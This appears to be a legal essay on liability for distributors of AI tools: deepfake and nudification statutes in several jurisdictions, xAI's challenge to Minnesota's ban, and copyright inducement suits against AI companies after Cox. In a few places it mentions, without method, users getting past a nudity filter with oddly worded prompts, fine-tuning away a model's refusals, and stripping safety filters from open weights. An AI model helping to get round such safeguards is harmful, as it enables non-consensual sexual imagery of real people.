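Suppose an app undresses people in photographs and also restores faded family pictures, and nine in ten customers pay for the undressing. A head shop with similar sales would have trouble under the federal paraphernalia law, which covers products "primarily" intended for drug use. The app's owner can argue in a Texas court that he also meant to restore pictures. The state could answer that the restoration feature is a sham, and it would probably win if the feature barely worked or nobody used it. But if several hundred people a month restore pictures with the app, the state has a weak case under this section, even though the app's main business is what the legislature wanted to stop.

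A literal reader could also argue that every commercial distributor intends to make money, so none of them has the sole intent of producing deepfakes. A court would probably reject that argument, because the section would then apply to almost nobody except hobbyists. It makes more sense to ask what the owner intended the system to *produce*. Still, the Supreme Court avoided this kind of argument in *Posters 'N' Things* by refusing to require purpose.

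A "sole intent" requirement also excludes the publisher of a general image model, however much the publisher knows about abuse. It probably excludes someone who fine-tunes a language model to remove all its refusals, because the resulting model is useful to novelists and security researchers as well as criminals. The clearest remaining target is someone who trains a model on child abuse images and distributes it for making more. That person has usually already committed a more serious crime by possessing the training images.

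Other parts of the Act narrow it further. A company is not liable merely because somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. These limits give developers of general tools a great deal of certainty but offer little to victims, who cannot sue under the Act.

Texas has another law that suits the undressing app better. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, explain that it lets a person depicted in a nudified image sue the owner of the website or app. The owner is liable if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it failed to take the image down promptly when told about it. It can also face criminal penalties. Because liability depends on what the owner knows, the law works for an app whose owner sees the pictures or receives the complaints,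 but it does little about a model file that people run at home.

### Primary purpose, design and adaptation

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians and others from imitation of their voices and likenesses. Most of it concerns people who use or publish an imitation. One provision covers anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The person imitated can sue, as can a record company that has an exclusive contract with them.

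The words "or function" matter when a distributor never wrote down what a tool was for, because a claimant can point to what it mainly does. A claimant would have a strong case against an add-on file that makes a general voice model sing like one living performer, published without her permission, whatever the uploader says about parody or research. A service that clones any voice a customer uploads is much harder to classify, because customers may be copying their own voices or those of actors they have paid. The claimant would need evidence of how much of the use is unlawful, such as usage logs, and a service with mostly lawful customers should fall outside the provision even if a few of them impersonate singers.

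The NO FAKES bill would create a similar rule nationwide. The version introduced in April 2025 follows the three prongs of the lock-breaking statute almost word for word. It would cover a product primarily designed to make unauthorised digital replicas of specifically identified people, one with only limited commercially significant use besides that, and one that its supplier markets for that purpose. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of a real person's voice or appearance. The add-on file for one singer would fall within the design prong, while a general cloning service would be covered mainly through its advertising. Unlike the Tennessee law, the bill gives nobody a claim until Congress passes it.

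Britain's Crime and Policing Bill defined a prohibited generator of child abuse images as a thing, including a program or electronic information, that is "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them. Someone who trains a general model on abuse images has adapted it, as has someone who makes an add-on file for the same purpose. The developer of the original model has done neither. Unlike in Texas, the prosecution doesn't have to show that abuse images were the file's only use. It also doesn't have to trace a particular image to the file.

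The offence also covers possession, so it applies to someone who downloads such a file even if they never run it. Prosecutors would rely on the training data, the file's name and description, and any test images the maker kept. The offence may not cover a model whose safety filters someone has removed, because removing a filter adapts the model for many kinds of image at once. Anyone advising a British distributor needs the commencement date as well as the text, since ministers often bring parts of an Act into force months after Parliament passes it.

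### Helpers, safeguards and nudify apps

Laws against sexual deepfakes have mostly punished the people who make or share the images. California's AB 621 also lets victims sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly helps with, the making or spreading of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running, such as web hosts and payment processors, have 30 days to stop providing their services after they receive notice with evidence. If a company continues after that, the law presumes that it is acting knowingly.

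That procedure avoids the problem copyright owners have had since *Cox*, because in California a precise notice starts a deadline. The law is still of limited use against someone who published model weights and had no further involvement. A notice can end a continuing service, but the publisher no longer provides one to people who already have the file.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make it an offence to create or supply AI tools that digitally remove people's clothes. After Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children around the new year, ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to create the offence. The plan targets tools for undressing people, so a general image editor would not break the rule just because a user misused it.

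European negotiators took a different approach in May 2026, when they agreed to add a prohibition to the EU AI Act. It covers AI systems intended to produce child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems, including general tools, that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. An image service that has tested its filters and repairs them when users find a way around them should comply even if some images get through. How the rule will apply to open weights is less clear, since anybody can remove the filters after downloading the file. Regulators could accept safeguards trained into the model, such as leaving nude images out of the training data, or decide that safeguards a downloader can easily undo are not reasonable.

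### What "allow a user to" sweeps in

Minnesota's legislators acted after hearing from three women whose trusted friend had made fake nude images of them. One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had made images of more than 80 other women. Another said a 12-year-old could make such an image of a classmate while walking between lessons. The bill passed with one vote against it across both chambers.

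The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from "allow[ing] a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image on the user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part the original did not. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The definition of "intimate part" comes from the state's criminal code and includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals.

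The text does not require intent or knowledge, and it has no exception for consent and no defence for a company that tried to prevent the misuse. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

Under this rule, a nudify app is covered even if it also restores family pictures, whatever its owner's motives. Prosecutors don't have to find a business plan or send an undercover agent to prove intent. "Allow" is therefore a much better standard than "sole intent" for commercial nudify apps.

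The difficult case is a general image editor that has a million users and blocks requests for nudity. One user gets past the filter with an oddly worded prompt and makes a fake nude of a colleague. If "allow" means only that the product made the picture possible, the company faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for an image it tried to prevent. But in ordinary English, a shopkeeper who locks the door does not allow a burglary. The text doesn't settle the question, but a court could reasonably read "allow" as covering only owners who permit nudification or leave it unchecked, which would remove much of the unfairness.

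Publishers of open weights also have to worry about the word "download". The statute exempts tools that require the user's technical skill, which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output". Installing a model on a home computer may take some skill, but typing a sentence to get a picture takes little skill in shaping the output. The exemption therefore probably doesn't protect model weights, though it does protect traditional photo editing.

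A publisher could reply that it no longer controls a file on someone else's machine, but the statute also covers owners, and the publisher did allow the download. It could better argue that "to nudify an image" describes all three verbs, so that a download counts only if the user wanted the model for nudifying. If ten of a thousand downloaders wanted it for that, the publisher would have ten violations under this reading. If every download of a capable model counts, it would have a thousand, with a maximum penalty of $500 million. The legislature's definitions don't settle which reading is right, so a court would have to choose.

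The separate ban on advertising applies to everyone, including advertising networks and reviewers with no control over the product. It is narrower than the wiretap law's advertising offence because it covers only promoting a service that actually nudifies. Someone who advertises an undressing app that doesn't work may have committed fraud but has not broken this ban.

### xAI's objections and the state's reply

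xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026. As Levy and Ortutay report, its 38-page complaint accepts that the state may ban the distribution of fake nudes of real people without their consent, but argues that this law "extends far beyond that goal". The main claim is that the ban violates the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, because it covers too much lawful expression and singles out images by their content. xAI adds that its terms of service already forbid nudification and that it suspends users who break them.

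Minnesota Attorney General Ellison's office replied on August 14 with its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It first argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok Imagine, the image generator, is a tool and xAI's own complaint describes the output as images that *users* create. The office relied on a 2024 decision about the statute against breaking digital locks, in which an appeals court compared selling circumvention tools to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. Courts have also treated code for 3D-printed guns as functional.

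The comparison works for a tool that opens a lock, because that tool does not create what is behind the lock. An image generator produces the pictures themselves, and Minnesota's rule depends on what a picture shows, so it looks much more like regulation of content than the state admitted. The state still had a strong practical point. xAI's evidence described image editing as a feature that the company can switch off selectively, so the law requires the owner to remove one capability without withdrawing the general tool.

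xAI's conduct supports both sides on this. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the company told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because of the fines, and according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, Grok had changed in the state before the judge ruled. So a hosted service can comply. It may do so by withdrawing lawful editing along with the unlawful kind, which is the chilling effect xAI complained about. The publisher of open weights has no such switch for one state.

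The state also argued that xAI cannot speak for its users, since it bans the images whose makers it claims to defend and has sued some of those makers. This argument is more convincing for fake nudes than for the uses xAI says the law wrongly forbids, such as political satire, where the company and its users want the same thing.

The parties disagreed most sharply over how much lawful expression the ban covers. xAI said that it covers pictures with no nudity. The state replied that a competitive swimmer who poses in trunks has chosen to be seen that way, whereas a man photographed in a suit has not, and the ban covers software that puts him in trunks. That reply concedes a good deal to xAI. By the same reasoning, the ban would appear to cover a clothing shop that lets a customer upload a photograph of herself in a coat and see how she would look in a bikini, even though she is the person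 in the picture and asked for the image.

When xAI objected that the law has no exception for consent, the state replied that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph. xAI also raised satire, giving the example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman, and the state replied that an artist may still make that picture in an ordinary photo editor. The state added that the realism requirement keeps parody outside the law because nobody takes a parody for fact. This is only partly right, because the statutory test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the *body part* is the politician's, and a picture can have a believable torso in a plainly absurd scene.

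The state answered xAI's objection to strict liability with the company's own figures for 2026: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children, and 244 arrests. It argued that a company that can count the abuse this precisely has no excuse for failing to stop it. It did not argue that "allow" requires some fault. The figures are a good argument for holding xAI liable, but they do little to justify the same penalty for a small developer who has no such knowledge. The attorney general could have answered xAI better by reading "allow" more narrowly, and a federal court must consider such a reading when it judges a law that nobody has yet enforced.

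The figures were more useful against xAI's challenge to the whole law before enforcement. To succeed, xAI had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial relative to its legitimate ones. The state could point to a great deal of illegal material, and it noted that xAI had not said how many lawful images it expected to lose. xAI's evidence consisted of one declaration and one company policy.

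xAI argued, finally, that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws, including its existing deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove such images. The state replied that these act after the harm, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures. It quoted *Grokster*, where the Supreme Court said that suing the distributor may be the only practical way to enforce rights against a widely shared product. The passage supports going after distributors, but the rule in *Grokster* requires proof that they promoted the wrong, and Minnesota's law does not.

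Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for xAI, called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). He compared it with Minnesota's older law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in *State v. Casillas* (2020). The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, and upheld the law because it was narrowly drawn, with exemptions and a focus on images shared without consent. The state's brief cites the same decision as proof that these images are "constitutionally unprotected", but the passage Masnick quotes does not hold that.

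*Casillas* is probably the best guide to how Minnesota could repair its ban. A version limited to images made without consent, with a defence for owners who take reasonable precautions, would still cover every commercial nudify app without covering the bikini shop or the editor whose filter failed once. This would be close to the European rule. The state would object that proving a lack of consent is slow when there are millions of images. One estimate that legislators saw put Grok's output at about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days.

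### The denials and the unexplained pause

xAI asked for an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank encouraged the two sides to agree on a temporary arrangement, but they could not. Frank's *Order* (2026) of July 31 refused the request because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The state pointed out that challengers to another Minnesota law due to start on the same day, a ban on prediction markets, had sued early enough to get a ruling in time.

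On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement until the case ended. He repeated the point about delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and held that the public interest favoured the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, along with the state's motion to dismiss, which he had already put on hold. xAI appealed the same day. Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026) reports that within a week Frank had refused to block enforcement during the appeal.

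Frank had refused to grant xAI an injunction, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted one for the duration of the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The order is surprising because the same court was strict about delay and harm only months earlier. In February 2026 it refused to help challengers to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. In the passage The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the court observed that the challengers could have been pursuing their case in the trial court, and that the court does not exist to give guidance on constitutional questions. The judges may have thought xAI's free-speech claim was strong, or the penalties unusually threatening. They issued no opinion, so their reasons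 are unknown and other courts have no reasoning to follow.

The pause may not protect other distributors. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, but xAI originally asked the trial judge to stop enforcement against xAI. Ellison is the only defendant, and an injunction against an attorney general does not ordinarily prevent private people from suing under a statute. A woman whose colleague nudified her picture with another company's app could still bring a claim, and that company would have to raise the constitutional arguments itself. If the law survives the appeal, the state may try to collect penalties for what distributors did during the pause, and American courts have not settled whether it can.

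## Evidence of purpose in copyright suits against AI companies

Judges have had little chance so far to interpret the statutes written for AI tools. They have ruled more often in copyright suits. Since *Cox*, a copyright owner trying to hold an AI company liable for its users' copying has usually needed evidence of purpose.

None of these cases has reached a verdict. Most of the rulings came on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. A defendant who has already answered the complaint can instead ask for judgment on the pleadings, which works in much the same way. A ruling that lets a claim proceed therefore does not establish that the allegations are true.

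| Case | Stage | Main evidence of purpose | Contributory claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grecco v. Twitter | Ruling on the pleadings, March 31, 2026 | More than 100 ignored notices | Continues |
| Nazemian v. NVIDIA | Motion to dismiss, May 5, 2026 | Scripts that download a dataset containing pirated books | Continues |
| Disney v. MiniMax | Motion to dismiss, May 22, 2026 | Adverts and paid posts showing the studios' characters | Continues |
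| Strike 3 v. Meta | Motion to dismiss, June 11, 2026 | Software and servers set up for file-sharing | Continues |
| Eight Mile v. Meta | Motion to dismiss, mid-2026 | Features for adding music to posts | Dismissed |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Motion for judgment on the pleadings, August 2026 | Knowledge of users' infringement | Given up by the newspapers |
| Disney v. Midjourney | Motion for judgment on the pleadings, filed July 2026 | Public display of pictures of the studios' characters | Awaiting a ruling |

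### MiniMax's advertisements

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued two companies, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, that operate under the name MiniMax. MiniMax's app, Hailuo AI, makes images and short videos from text prompts. According to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, MiniMax called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures and videos of the studios' superheroes. It also had "paid partnerships" with Instagram users, who showed off the app with the same characters. Another law firm, Offit Kurman, adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". The studios sent MiniMax a letter documenting the infringement, but MiniMax carried on.

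The Singapore company moved to dismiss the case, citing *Cox* and arguing that American copyright law does not reach training done abroad, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026). Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. denied the motion. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes his finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". On inducement, he relied on the allegation that MiniMax had trained its model on the characters and then used them to advertise what the app could do.

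MiniMax's slogan alone would prove little, because it could appeal to anyone who wants to make a film and can't afford a crew. After *Hikma*, a court should ask what the company encouraged, not what a customer might read into its words. An advertisement featuring Spider-Man is stronger evidence, because it shows customers an infringing use and suggests they try it. The tutorials are stronger still, because in *Grokster* the Supreme Court gave instructing people in an infringing use as an example of inducement. The letter MiniMax ignored shows only that it knew about the infringement.

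It is less clear which copyright owners can rely on such advertisements. *Grokster* did not require separate proof for each title, so a studio can probably use the advertisements to support claims over characters that never appeared in them. An illustrator whose drawings Hailuo can also imitate would find it harder to rely on them, because an advertisement showing superheroes is weak evidence that MiniMax wanted people to copy her work. The studios also have a simpler claim over the advertisements themselves, because MiniMax made the copies that appear in them.

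### NVIDIA's download scripts

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models. Three novelists, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, allege that the toolkit came with scripts that automatically download a dataset called The Pile and prepare it for training. One part of The Pile held about 196,640 books, which the novelists say came from a pirate site.

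In its brief on *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the product was the whole toolkit, which customers also use for work such as speech recognition and biomolecular analysis. It said the download feature was optional, was off by default and could fetch any dataset, including the customer's own. It also said that it had never promoted the feature for piracy, and that the novelists had not named any customer who used it to download The Pile.

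The novelists' lawyers answered that they were suing over the scripts alone. NVIDIA had compared its toolkit to Microsoft Word, which people can also use on pirated documents. In *Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (Nath and colleagues, 2026), the lawyers replied that the comparison would be fair if Word had a function that fetched pirated material and put it into the document. They also cited a passage in the complaint, apparently quoting NVIDIA, about downloading and extracting 30 Pile files in about 70 minutes. They argued that NVIDIA had sped up infringement that would otherwise have taken too long.

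Judge Jon Tigar sided with the novelists on this claim, writing that the scripts allegedly had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement", quoted in TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026). This allegation was enough to support the claim that the service was tailored to infringement. He also found that the novelists had adequately alleged inducement, because NVIDIA had written and distributed the code. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he rejected the argument that inducement requires advertising, treating advertising as only one example of an inducing act.

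Treating the script as the product, rather than the whole toolkit, was decisive. The toolkit has many lawful uses, so judging it as a whole would let NVIDIA defeat the claim that its product was tailored to infringement, whereas the script may have no lawful uses. Patent courts have taken the same approach. In *i4i v. Microsoft* (2010), the Federal Circuit considered an editing feature in Word rather than Word as a whole.

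Tigar's reasoning needs a limit, because almost any lawful product has some function that can be described so narrowly that all it does is infringe. A general image model can draw Elsa from *Frozen*, and nobody would say that drawing Elsa without permission has substantial lawful uses. But nobody wrote that ability as a separate component, as someone at NVIDIA wrote the script. The reasoning therefore applies well to code, settings files and add-on files that a distributor supplies with a model, and poorly to one of the many things a general model can do.

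NVIDIA may still win on the facts. If the script does work with any dataset, it has lawful uses. The Pile also contains much besides books, and some customers might persuade a court that downloading it for research was fair use, so NVIDIA would not have induced any infringement by them. The novelists also have yet to prove that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes.

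Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the novelists to try again. He reasoned that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but could not stop customers from getting pirated books, and that the novelists had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers. A publisher of downloadable model weights could make the same argument.

### Meta's use of BitTorrent

Two suits against Meta concern how it gathered training data. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, and they usually get faster downloads if they upload pieces at the same time.

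Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, alleges that Meta used BitTorrent to take at least 2,396 of its films between 2018 and 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes how Strike 3 linked the downloads to Meta. Similar files, such as several with "dragon" in the title, were downloaded on the same days through Meta's corporate internet addresses and through others that Strike 3 says Meta used to hide its activity. Eight episodes of *Ted Lasso* were once downloaded out of order through these addresses. Judge Eumi Lee found it implausible that individual employees had made these choices for their own entertainment.

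In its contributory claim, Strike 3 seeks to hold Meta responsible for its employees' downloading. Lee wrote that providing servers, networks and accounts would not be enough after *Cox*. She let the claim continue because Meta had allegedly set up an algorithm and private cloud servers for the downloading, and she considered these active steps to encourage infringement.

Lee's ruling is further evidence that building a tool can count as encouragement, but it is weak authority on distributors. A company that orders its staff to copy films is liable on a more direct basis than inducement, and Meta did not give these tools to anyone outside the company. Lee also called the tools "tailored" to infringement, although cloud servers and BitTorrent have many lawful uses.

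The other case is *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by book authors. On March 25, 2026, hours after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Judge Vince Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta had helped strangers copy books by uploading pieces of them. He did not decide whether the claim was sound. Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* that he called their lawyers' reasons for not raising it earlier "a bunch of doubletalk".

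Meta says that uploading is an inherent feature of BitTorrent. If Meta uploaded only because the software does so automatically, or to speed up its own downloads, it was indifferent to what other users received, and under *Cox* indifference is not intent. The authors' direct infringement claim, that Meta itself distributed their books, doesn't depend on what Meta wanted other users to do.

### Claims that plaintiffs dropped or lost

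Before *Cox*, newspapers suing OpenAI could rely on what the company knew about its users. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let their contributory infringement claim continue, partly because they alleged "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). That December, he allowed a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis under a test of "actual or constructive knowledge", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025).

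In June 2026 OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, arguing that *Cox* had abolished the material contribution test. The *New York Times* abandoned the claim within weeks. In early August Judge Stein denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the newspapers had already agreed to what it asked for. He dismissed their material contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT induces infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reproduces the order.

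The *Times* and the *Daily News* had also asked to add contributory theories against Microsoft, based on its involvement in training OpenAI's models. Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for asking so late. So no judge has decided whether OpenAI or Microsoft did anything to encourage infringement. Ziff Davis dropped its claims too, but Stein dismissed those about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could sue over them again if it found evidence of inducement.

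In November 2025, a secondary infringement claim by Advance Local Media and other publishers against the AI developer Cohere survived a motion to dismiss, on theories of both inducement and contributory infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The publishers dropped the claim in July 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most such claims against AI companies will end the same way. It argues that a technology able to produce new, non-infringing work will almost never count as designed only for infringement, and that plaintiffs will usually lack evidence of inducement.

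The first half of that prediction is sound for a general model. The second half is too pessimistic for plaintiffs like the film studios, who found evidence of purpose in MiniMax's advertising. News publishers are in a worse position, because a chatbot company has little reason to advertise free copies of newspaper articles, while a video app can attract customers by showing superheroes in its ads.

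A plaintiff can also lose by relying on ordinary product features to show purpose. Eight Mile Style, which owns many of Eminem's songs, sued Meta over the music libraries of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and over features that let people add songs to their posts. The case concerns social media, but many AI apps have similar remix buttons. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court dismissed the contributory claim because Eight Mile had not plausibly alleged that any user infringed its songs with those features, and because encouraging people to use a feature with substantial lawful uses is not encouraging infringement. An advertisement showing users how to put an unlicensed Eminem song in a video would have been much better evidence. Eight Mile's direct claim, that Meta itself stored copies of the songs, is still pending.

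### Grecco v. Twitter and ignored notices

The photographer Michael Grecco's company alleges that it sent Twitter (now X) more than 100 notices about his pictures and that Twitter did nothing. On March 31, 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal trial court in California let the company's direct, contributory and vicarious infringement claims continue. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that, for now, *Cox* does not protect a company that is willfully blind to specific infringement.

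That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, where the notices also concerned specific infringements and keeping the accused subscribers connected did not show intent. Cox's warnings to its subscribers helped to show that it had not encouraged infringement, but a company that gives no warnings does not necessarily encourage it. Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for intent.

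A better argument against Twitter is that it stored the photographs on its own system and could delete them, which might support a direct or vicarious claim. Ignoring precise notices is still risky for the operator of a hosted model, because other trial judges may follow the footnote until an appeals court rejects it. The film studios say they sent letters to both MiniMax and Midjourney, and they are suing both in the court that decided *Grecco*.

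### Stability AI and an executive's boast

Courts had begun to consider AI inducement before *Cox*. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued several companies over the image model Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their claim of induced infringement against Stability continue, according to The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved*. The artists relied on a statement by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick thought the allegations went beyond knowledge of possible misuse and supported an inference that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Has Andersen v. Stability AI order given life to active inducement claims* asked whether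 the order would revive such claims in other AI suits.

The artists' claim against Stability is weaker now. Mostaque was boasting about what the model could do, and he did not suggest that anyone use it to copy an artist's work. The boast cannot be literally true, since no known method recovers pictures from a file 50,000 times smaller. If the artists argue that Stability designed the model for infringement, *Cox* requires them to show that it has no substantial lawful use. They almost certainly can't show that for a general image model. Promotional material like MiniMax's would be stronger evidence.

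### Midjourney's pending motion

Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image and video generator. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. has filed a similar suit. According to Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the plaintiffs allege that a short prompt can produce a protected character without naming it, that Midjourney publicly uses such pictures to attract and upgrade subscribers, and that it ignored their letters. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), a filing on how the case should proceed, the studios complained that Midjourney added a feature after they sued that turns pictures of their characters into videos.

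In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt for judgment on the pleadings. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* describes the motion as following OpenAI's successful strategy, although OpenAI succeeded because its opponents gave up. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service, and that the studios allege no affirmative encouragement. Midjourney also argues that there is no evidence it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

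The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which leaves room for claims of intentional promotion. They described their complaints as "replete with allegations" of intent and objected that the motion doesn't address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney responded on August 25 that the studios' case was a mixture of conclusory allegations, unreasonable inferences and other people's actions (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided the motion yet.

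Midjourney's point about missing evidence comes too early, because on this motion Kronstadt has to accept the studios' factual allegations. If the complaints allege that Midjourney chose particular pictures of the studios' characters to show potential customers, the case looks much like MiniMax and the claim should survive. If they describe only a gallery that automatically displays whatever users make, Midjourney has a reasonable argument. A different judge of the same court decided MiniMax, so Kronstadt can consider that ruling but doesn't have to follow it. Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the direct and vicarious claims will remain, and Midjourney, unlike NVIDIA, can see what its customers make and close their accounts.

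### Test prompts by the plaintiffs' lawyers

A copyright owner's lawyers can prompt an AI service until it produces an infringing image, then include that image in the complaint. In the MiniMax case, Judge Blumenfeld accepted samples made by the studios' lawyers as plausible evidence that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". His opinion reproduces an example from the complaint showing R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026).

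These samples show what the service can do but reveal little about the company's purpose. They also don't show that any customer infringed, since a studio's lawyers presumably have the studio's permission to copy its characters.

Midjourney objected that the samples can also mislead. The studios agreed to hand over the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and the other pictures generated alongside them, but Midjourney wanted the remaining prompts and outputs too. It argued that the studios could otherwise pass off "their own engineered images" as infringement by customers and inflate the damages (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). The court did not order the studios to disclose the remaining material.

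Midjourney had a point about the failed attempts, because a judge who sees only the successful picture can't tell whether the service draws Batman on the first try or once in 300. But Midjourney can rerun the disclosed prompts itself, and it has its customers' real prompts, which would be better evidence for both sides. When a model's weights are open, there is no central log of users' prompts, but anyone can repeat the test.

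Someone collecting samples for a case should record every attempt, with the exact prompt, the model version and the settings. Separate counts of prompts that name the character and prompts that don't also help, since the service itself may be the direct infringer when the user never asked for the character.

### Pictures posted by users

Midjourney's objection about third-party conduct raises the other recurring problem. People post many AI-generated pictures online, and a plaintiff can easily collect hundreds that infringe. Before *Cox*, such evidence could help show that the company knew about infringement, as in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. Now a post that a user made without the company's involvement proves, at most, that the user infringed and perhaps that the company knew.

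A user's post becomes evidence of the company's purpose when the company adopts it. A company that pays an Instagram user to post a video of Spider-Man, as MiniMax allegedly did, is advertising through that user. Reposting a customer's picture on the company's own account has much the same effect, because an employee saw the picture and decided to use it as promotion. A gallery that automatically displays popular pictures is weaker evidence, but it becomes stronger if staff choose what appears there or leave infringing pictures up because they attract subscribers.

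The investigator needs to find out who made each post, who chose to publish it and whether the company paid. The company's instructions to the people it pays are the hardest evidence to get. A message asking an influencer to use Spider-Man would be far better evidence than the finished video, which the influencer might have made on their own initiative. A plaintiff usually has to write the complaint without such messages and rely on public information, such as the sponsorship label on the post.

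## Evidence of purpose in apps that make fake nude images

Someone suing a nudify site can often quote its home page as evidence of its purpose, while the studios suing Midjourney have to argue about who chose the pictures in its gallery. Most customers of nudify sites couldn't run an image model themselves, so the sites have to tell them plainly what is for sale. Apple and Google ban nudification in their app stores, so developers who offer it there keep it out of the app's description.

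### What the open sites advertise

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied 20 easily found nudify sites. They collected names from campaign groups and from "top" lists in Google search results, and stopped when new lists added no more sites. This gave them 24 sites, four of which had disappeared by July 2024. They went through the remaining 20 as a customer would, from the first screen to the attempt to delete an account. They uploaded no photographs, so they recorded what the sites promised but not whether the tools worked. For a liability rule based on purpose, the promises are more useful evidence than the tools' performance.

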